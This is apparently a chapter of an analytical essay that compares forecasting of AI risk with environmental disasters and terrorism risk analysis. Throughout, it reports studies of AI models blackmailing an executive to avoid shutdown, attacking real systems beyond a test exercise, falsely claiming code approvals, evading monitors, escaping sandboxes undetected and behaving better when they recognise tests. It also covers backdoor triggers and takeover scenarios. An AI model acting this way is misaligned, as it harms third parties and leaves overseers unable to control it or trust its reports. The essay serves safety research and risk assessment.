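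This experiment tests cause more cleanly than historical data on pollution usually allow, and it shows that a narrow flaw in training can make a model worse in unrelated areas. Because the researchers caused the misalignment on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models become misaligned, and a misaligned answer does no harm by itself. Another version is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests. The team trained a model on data in which the code was insecure only when a certain marker appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have passed it.

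In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at an invented firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's assigned goal and the firm's plans, the misbehaviour stopped. In some models, either the threat or the conflict alone was enough to bring it back.

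The study supports the premise that a system may resist shutdown without being asked to. But the researchers built a story in which blackmail was almost the only way out, and they knew of no such case in real use. The 96 percent rate applies to that story, and the experiment did not try to estimate how often ordinary work would put a model in a similar position.

In July 2026, a test of Claude Mythos 5 did harm outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set the model a hacking exercise and left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one run it attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment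 Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

Nine runs in 43 is 21 percent, but this rate also comes from unusual conditions, since the model had been told to break into something and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. The incident does counter the complaint that such behaviour occurs only in invented stories. It is weaker evidence for a takeover, because the model used forbidden means to finish a task that people had given it, which is very different from pursuing a goal of its own for months.

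Evidence from ordinary use suggests lower rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. About 2 percent of sessions contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of evading monitoring. Some agents merged code into a project without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

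Developers can also search their records on a scale that no pollution inspector could match, but they still have to know where to look. Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth and then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. In all four, the evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had made this false. The company's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it did not include a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

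### How recognising a test changes the result

Testing an AI model can change how it behaves, whereas assaying a sample of ore leaves the rest of the deposit as it was. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. The model blackmailed an executive in the scenario in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

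That comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because something else in a run could have affected both. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking, and the rate of such behaviour across 26 tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the training also led the model to reason more often about being in a test. Covert behaviour became rarer when the researchers added that idea to the model's written reasoning and more common when they removed it. So some of the improvement came from the training and some from the model's recognising the tests, though nobody could say exactly how much. A later post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), points out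 that researchers can still study this directly in current models.

Test recognition is now common. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model can consider this without acting differently, so Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of a test affected behaviour. Investigators examined readouts of the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored whether awareness had shaped a substantive choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the judge found that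 it had in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

As cheema complains, these figures leave out the direction and size of the effect. Recognising a test might make a model behave better, or it might lead the model to take a harmful option because it assumes nobody can get hurt, as Mythos 5 apparently did. The two errors need opposite corrections, and a reader can't tell which to make from a percentage that combines them.

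The best evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a programming task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The author calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days and used one task.

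In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by contrast, all six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would respect in real use.

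These results may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentioned a test and revealed what it measured, and that kind of information mattered in OpenAI's experiment. If that is the explanation, the worry that models behave well whenever someone is watching is too simple, and how often a model recognises a test is a poor guide to how far the result is off. The correction would depend on what the model thinks the tester wants.

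Good results are also hard to interpret when a model can recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic weakened a sandbox, an environment meant to confine a model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the drop. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over the same two explanations when models newer than Mythos 5 did better in recreations of the July incident.

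Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that 95 percent of sound models and 20 percent of faulty ones pass a test. A pass then reduces the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If faulty models recognise the test and 90 percent of them pass, a pass reduces the chance only to 9.5 percent, so the tester learns almost nothing from it. A failure would still raise the chance from 10 percent to 18 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

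Pollution regulators have faced this problem too, though with car software rather than with pollutants themselves. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only then. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers uncovered this by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model can behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Even so, measuring behaviour in ordinary use also works quite well for AI models, at least for everyday faults.

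OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that imitates ordinary use to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. Models suspected a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the new frequency better than older methods did in 12 of 15 comparisons. The sample is small, but this is a good kind of evidence because the predictions could have been wrong. The method is of little use for predicting rare catastrophes, because ordinary conversations seldom give a model a chance to cause one.

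### Watching models in use

If tests before release are unreliable, developers can monitor models during use and block harmful actions. The monitor is usually another AI model, which reads the monitored model's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties of models that make monitoring possible and concluded that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

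One of these properties is that models have needed to write down their working to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the AISI findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. When a model can write less of its reasoning, a monitor that reads that reasoning has less evidence to work with.

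AISI also asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected version of the sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps. The experiment measured what the model could do on request, so a model that had the same ability but would never use it unprompted would get the same score.

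### Hazards that respond to defences

Risk analysts commonly rank hazards by multiplying the probability of each one by its consequence. For terrorism, the US Department of Homeland Security has used a version with three factors:

risk = P(attack) × P(success, if attacked) × consequence

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that this works for floods and reactor faults but fails for people who study the defences before they choose a target. In one of their examples, an attack would have a 30 percent chance of success at port A and a 60 percent chance at port B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The attacker has the resources for only one attack and chooses port B because it is more likely to succeed there.

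Now suppose the defender has enough guards to cut these chances by a total of 50 percentage points, divided between the ports in any way. A defender who follows the formula and expects the attack at B would send all the guards there.

| Defence | Success at A | Success at B | Expected deaths if the attack stays at B | Expected deaths if the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% | 600,000 | 600,000 |
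| All guards at B | 30% | 10% | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Most at B, some at A | 20% | 20% | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Sending every guard to B would be right if the threat were a storm that always hit B. An attacker would hit A instead, and expected deaths would be three times what the formula predicted. Dividing the guards works better because it leaves no easy target. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows more generally that a defender should concentrate resources where they do most good against chance, but spread them to protect the weakest site against an opponent.

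The defender's estimate can also be self-defeating. If an attacker learns which attacks the analysts consider most likely and avoids them, those attacks become the least likely. Even when the analysts keep their ranking secret, the attacker may learn things they don't know. In Brown and Cox's example, the probability that the attacker chooses port A is 0, 30 or 40 percent, depending on how much the attacker can find out about each port beforehand. A defender who doesn't know how much the attacker can find out has no good reason to pick one of these probabilities.

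The analysts Brown and Cox had criticised, led by Ezell, answered that intelligence experts already account for terrorists' knowledge and that toy examples prove little about real cases. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that experts cannot account for knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right about the logic, but Ezell's complaint still has some force, because a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice, or by how much.

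For AI, the tests and monitors are the equivalent of the guards. Developers look for misbehaviour, train the model until the tests no longer find it, and then estimate the remaining risk from the improved results. That estimate would be reasonable for a fault that doesn't respond to tests, but when the hazard is strategic, the remaining misbehaviour will tend to be where nobody tested. This can happen even if the model isn't cunning. Training that rewards good test results can produce a model that behaves well everywhere, or one that behaves well only when something looks like a test, and the results alone don't show which it is.

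A developer can still multiply probability by consequence, but cannot treat the probability as a fixed property of the system, like the yearly chance of a flood, because it may change when the defences change. This problem applies mainly to the takeover version of the forecast, although in the gradual version companies that want to avoid a rule on AI will look for gaps in it, as refiners or carmakers would.

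The same responsiveness can also help a defender. Brown and Cox found that the risk in their example was lowest when the attacker could learn the most, because an attacker who can see that neither attack will work may attempt neither. This kind of deterrence does not arise in the analysis of floods. An AI model that expects a monitor to catch it might also be deterred. Monitoring would then be effective in use for the same reason that tests are misleading, but it would protect people only as long as the model's expectation was correct.

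### From weaker systems to stronger ones

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that solving evaluation awareness would not be enough, even if every test then showed exactly how a model behaves. They argue that training adjusts a model until it behaves well in the situations that training contains, but doesn't let developers choose the aims behind the behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which gave people appetites that spread their genes in the conditions of the time. Once people had the technology, they invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.

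An AI system much stronger than today's will have options that no earlier system had, including escaping human control permanently. Developers can't test how it behaves when it really could escape, because if it behaves badly, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. So a method of making AI safe has to work the first time it is used on such a system. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

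This is a strong argument that tests on weaker systems cannot settle the matter, but it may not show that they are nearly worthless. Engineers extrapolate from models in wind tunnels, and toxicologists from rats, and both are often right. A toxicologist can give a rat a hundred times the usual dose, and AI developers can try something similar by staging a false opportunity to escape. But a model capable enough to use a real opportunity is probably also capable enough to suspect that it is being tested.

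More optimistic people reply that developers won't leap from harmless systems to all-powerful ones. Developers release a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, and with each one they have a chance to find out that their methods have stopped working. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this argument, citing the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists what could undermine the argument, including abilities or tendencies that change suddenly with scale and models that are more aware of being evaluated than the company believes.

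The series has at least produced evidence in both directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in its cyber tests. The company kept that rating for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an often critical reading of the company's documents.

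A run of safe models is stronger evidence that the next one will be safe if the next one is similar to them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next trial will fail after *n* successes. After twenty safe generations, the risk from the next would be about 4.5 percent. That is already uncomfortably high, and the rule assumes that all the trials are alike, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. It is more useful to predict each new model's behaviour from the last one's, as OpenAI's simulations do, and to see whether the errors shrink or grow as models become more capable. If the errors kept shrinking, that would be some reason to trust the next prediction, and a stronger reason if the models had also been gaining new options.

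Failed attempts might also provide warnings. Before any system could take over, there should be systems that can steal money or copy themselves but not get away with it. Brown and Cox's work suggests that such warnings might not come, because a patient attacker would wait until success was nearly certain, and its long inactivity would reveal nothing about its intention. But there would be no warnings only if every misaligned system were that patient. If ten misaligned systems each had a 20 percent chance of acting too early, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would give itself away would be 89 percent. Copies of one model would not be independent, so this argument is stronger in a world with many different developers than in one where a single developer is far ahead.

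Another objection is that present systems may not be agents in the sense the argument needs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Those researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. On this view, a model that blackmails an executive may be continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine. It would take on a different role with the next prompt, and nothing like an aim would carry over.

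That is a fair criticism of how people have described some experiments. It is less reassuring about harm, because Mythos 5 targeted real people, whatever its reasoning was. A takeover would also require an aim that persists across many tasks and guides long plans, and the laboratory evidence for such aims is still limited. Mythos 5 would state that an attack harms real people and then carry it out, which to that extent looks more like inconsistency than a hidden plan.

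But the objection also weakens the case for optimism. If today's models lack lasting aims, their good behaviour is not evidence about how systems with lasting aims would behave, and none of the safe releases so far has tested such a system. Someone who dismisses the blackmail experiments because the models were only playing a part cannot consistently count the same models' good conduct as proof that the training worked. Companies are meanwhile training models to work on their own for longer, which requires them to hold on to a goal through setbacks.

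## Past cases of abrupt change and the case for a jump in AI

Developers can learn from a series of increasingly powerful models only if each one is fairly similar to the last. Many people who fear AI expect a jump instead, though some forecast a gradual catastrophe. Some of the best-known environmental disasters were abrupt, although people who expect a jump in AI tend to contrast it with environmental damage, which they picture as slow enough to watch.

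### The ozone hole and the cod collapse

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Models of the time predicted a slow, modest loss. In 1984 the US National Research Council put the eventual global loss at 2 to 4 percent. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station each October had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but its software marked very low readings as probable errors, and scientists were still checking them.

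Chlorine had been rising steadily, but the ozone loss was abrupt because of chemistry that the models had left out. Thin clouds form in the stratosphere during the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their surfaces turn harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones. The main process that then destroys ozone requires two molecules of chlorine monoxide to meet, so doubling their number roughly quadruples the rate.

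Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after Farman's paper. They agreed to halve their use of CFCs before scientists had fully proved that chlorine caused the ozone hole, and later agreed to stop almost entirely. Because CFCs last for decades, scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only around 2066. Twenty-eight months is remarkably quick for a treaty, but METR's time horizons have lately doubled every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would grow more than 200-fold in the same period.

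The collapse of the cod off Newfoundland was abrupt for different reasons. Fleets caught a record 810,000 tonnes of northern cod in 1968, and catches then fell sharply. Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977, and in the mid-1980s it allowed catches of up to 266,000 tonnes a year. Inshore fishermen complained that cod were getting scarce, but government scientists relied partly on offshore trawlers' hourly catches, which looked healthy. By 1989 the scientists had concluded that the stock was much smaller than they had thought, and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The government, worried about jobs, set it at 235,000. By the time it closed the fishery in July 1992, the spawning stock was about 1 percent of its size in the early 1960s. The closure put some 30,000 people out of work. It was supposed to last two years, but apart from some limited inshore fishing it lasted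 until 2024.

The trawlers' catch rate was misleading because crews with sonar could find the last dense shoals. If the catch rate is proportional to *N*^0.3, for instance, where *N* is the size of the stock, a 90 percent fall in the stock only halves the catch rate.

A fixed quota also makes the end sudden. Suppose that a stock of 1 million tonnes grows by 20 percent a year before fishing. A catch of 200,000 tonnes a year would leave it the same size for ever. With a catch of 220,000, the stock shrinks by only 2 percent in the first year and is still at two-thirds of its original size after eight, but it is gone within fourteen. (The real cod also suffered from unusually cold water, and scientists disagree about how much this mattered.)

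In both disasters the cause changed smoothly or stayed constant, but the harm came abruptly. Steady progress in AI capability is therefore weak evidence that any harm from AI would also arrive steadily. A system that gets slightly better at each step of escaping its controls could go from nearly always failing to succeeding more than half the time. If an escape takes twenty steps and the chance of success at each rises from 80 to 97 percent, the chance of completing all twenty rises from about 1 percent to 54 percent.

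Governments acted much faster on ozone than on cod, partly because a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas closing the fishery took away a region's livelihood. AI also has only a few leading developers, but a halt to AI development would stop them from improving their main product.

### Catastrophe by small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for a gradual AI catastrophe. It argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because both need people's work. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national output for more than a century, and consumers, who get most of their money from working, buy about 70 percent of that output. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has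 reason to keep them healthy and educated. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive, and Kulveit and colleagues think that governments funded by AI profits would be too.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people notice this and use one institution to correct another, the problem can move somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody needs to be poor, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also use some of that money to lobby against limits on it.

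Ordinary economic figures could mislead people here, as the catch rate misled the scientists in Newfoundland. In the milder version of the scenario, output grows fast and people may even become richer, while the economy responds less and less to what they want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, though nobody knows what level of either would be too high.

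*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In the second kind, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The collapse itself could be as quick as that of the cod, and someone watching only for large disasters would miss the years when it could still be prevented.

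Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts leave out resistance. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how they spread. Jedlička expects political movements, conflict and differences between countries to redirect or reverse the trend, and thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists. Kneese and Ridker made a similar complaint about World3.

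This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default outcome, but it is weaker for the later stages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest, and that governments could replace soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, with machines that would obey it. If so, resistance would have to come while governments still needed people, which may be before most people feel any harm.

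### How often technology jumps

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected evidence on whether AI capability might jump. It examined 38 historical trends in areas such as bridge building, explosives and communication, and was last substantially updated in 2020. It measured a discontinuity, or jump, by how many years ahead of the past trend the progress came. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

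AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust jump, and ten events produced all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress. Chess program ratings showed no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for recognising images, was not a ten-year jump either, although the comparison used only two earlier years of data.

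The group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the one-third figure as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Only 1.4 percent of new data points were large and robust jumps. The results also depend on what one measures and which curve one expects. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosions cheaper. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

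The survey is also hard to apply to AI because it measures jumps in years of progress, which makes them easy to find in slow trends and nearly impossible to find in fast ones. At one doubling every 3.6 months, ten years of progress in time horizons is 33 doublings. A ten-year discontinuity would therefore require a horizon about ten billion times longer than the trend predicted, but a far smaller jump could still be dangerous.

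Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, is a recent candidate for such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses a chart to estimate that the model scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, so the model arrived about four months early. The post's second method, which compares the slopes of fitted trends, puts it over six months early. AI Impacts would not count either result as a discontinuity, but a developer who had planned to use those months for safety tests would not have had them.

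Some inventions in the survey also changed the rate of later progress. The number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and after the printing press it doubled every 43 years. A lasting change in the rate of progress can matter more than a single jump, particularly if each improvement speeds up the next.

### The equation that made population infinite

World population once seemed to grow in this way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), published a paper in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Its title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted an equation to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

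*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the denominator approaches zero and the population grows without bound.

The exponent is close enough to 1 to be treated as 1. The population then grows at a yearly rate of *N* divided by 179 billion. This rate doubles when the population doubles, from 1.7 percent at three billion people to 3.4 percent at six billion.

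| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

A common explanation for the early fit is that a larger population produces more ideas, which lead to better tools and crops, which support a still larger population. The economist Michael Kremer tested this explanation in 1993. For most of history, extra food mostly led to more children.

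That link broke in the second half of the twentieth century. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s, and now they have a little over two. Richer and better-educated people with reliable contraception chose smaller families, so more output no longer meant more people. The equation would put the population growth rate above 4 percent today, but the rate peaked at around 2 percent in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent without any resource having to run out.

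The break takes a long time to show in the table. Population was slightly above the equation's prediction when birth rates began to fall, and did not drop below it until the mid-1990s, about 25 years after growth had started to slow. Until then, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the theory was accurate.

Calling the paper simply a failed prophecy would be unfair. Rocha (2026), drawing on conversations with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the paper was partly tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population, and wanted humanity to regulate its numbers before scarcity did. He was right that some regulation would appear, although much of it came from couples deciding how many children they wanted.

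### Whether AI could restore the feedback

A richer AI company can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher, whereas a richer society cannot easily make parents want more children. If the copies find better methods, each chip can do more research, and the company may earn more money to buy further chips. On this argument, fast growth in population and technology stopped because the number of researchers stopped keeping up, and AI would remove that limit by letting extra output produce extra researchers again.

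The main objection is that ideas become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the dispute as a condition. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing they need to reach a given ability. Progress in *A* will keep accelerating, even with no growth in human staff or computing power, if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

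where *a* is the direct percentage change in the pace of discovery when *A* rises by 1 percent, *b* is the percentage change in that pace when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and *c* is the percentage change in AI capability when *A* rises by 1 percent. If the sum is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially. Below 1, its percentage growth slows down, and above 1, it speeds up as population growth did before 1960.

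In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up. If *a* were 0.3 for AI, the loop through better AI researchers would have to contribute more than 0.7 for the total to exceed 1. So even having AI do all AI research would not be enough on its own to produce a jump.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated in September 2026 that, for the loop to cross the threshold, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents at about 9 percent, but they think the effect has been getting stronger and do not rule out that the loop will cross the threshold soon. Their estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be inaccurate.

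Even a loop above the threshold could weaken later. AI might write code well but choose poor experiments, so that scarce human judgement limits progress, or companies might run short of data or of computing power for experiments. Any of these could slow AI progress, just as smaller families kept population from following von Foerster's curve. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration confined to narrow skills, in which AI becomes very good at raising AI benchmark scores but improves more slowly at work in the wider economy. In that case the measured trend would rise sharply, but most people would notice a much smaller change.

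### The evidence from Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the best outside evidence so far on whether this loop is running. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

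The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders also cannot see most of the evidence behind the estimate, because Anthropic redacted it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it redacted details that could speed up other developers. This may well be true, and the redactions would also protect the company's commercial lead. METR itself wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

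*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they do give it access and free use of their models. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and its finding should make people take the loop more seriously. But outsiders largely have to trust METR's account, whereas NASA could compare Farman's ozone readings with its own satellite data.

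METR's other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that a company may also be slow to notice its own progress. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Doubling overall progress would take a much larger increase in research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

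1. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments stay the same, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

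Cotra finds the result close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. But the calculation depends on the second step. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

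In this model, doubling the pace with labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough. Tadepalli concludes that this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. His calculation weakens the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, but the pace still increased. If the company bought the extra compute because AI was helping, the feedback loop still operates through the company's budget.

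It is also unclear how long the faster pace will last. Epoch AI compared several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It attributed the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. For a while, an invention that raises the pace once produces much the same data as a loop that raises it repeatedly. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress would imply superintelligence within a year. Von Foerster's curve also extrapolated compounding growth, and it kept fitting the data for decades after people's behavior had stopped matching its assumptions.

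### Power, chips and methods

Physical shortages are the most obvious thing that might slow AI down. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* lists late grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment among the limits on growth. Doubling in five years means growing by about 15 percent a year, which is very slow for AI even though it is very fast for electricity use.

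A shortage of power matters less if most progress comes from better algorithms. In December, Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still ranked computing power among the most important resources for research. Anthropic is well placed to know this, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

In World3, growth drains the stock that it depends on, as burning coal depletes coal reserves. AI is structurally different because algorithms are not used up when they run. A company that discovers a better algorithm can apply it to every chip it owns without waiting for a power station. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match the early language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Five more years at that rate would make the same hardware about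 a hundred times as effective at that task, while electricity use only doubled.

But researchers need hardware to find the next method, because they have to test their ideas. In Tadepalli's model, ten times as much labour with no extra research compute speeds up progress only about 3.5 times. If AI researchers have more ideas than they can test, the gain could be even smaller. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence was because of the redactions.

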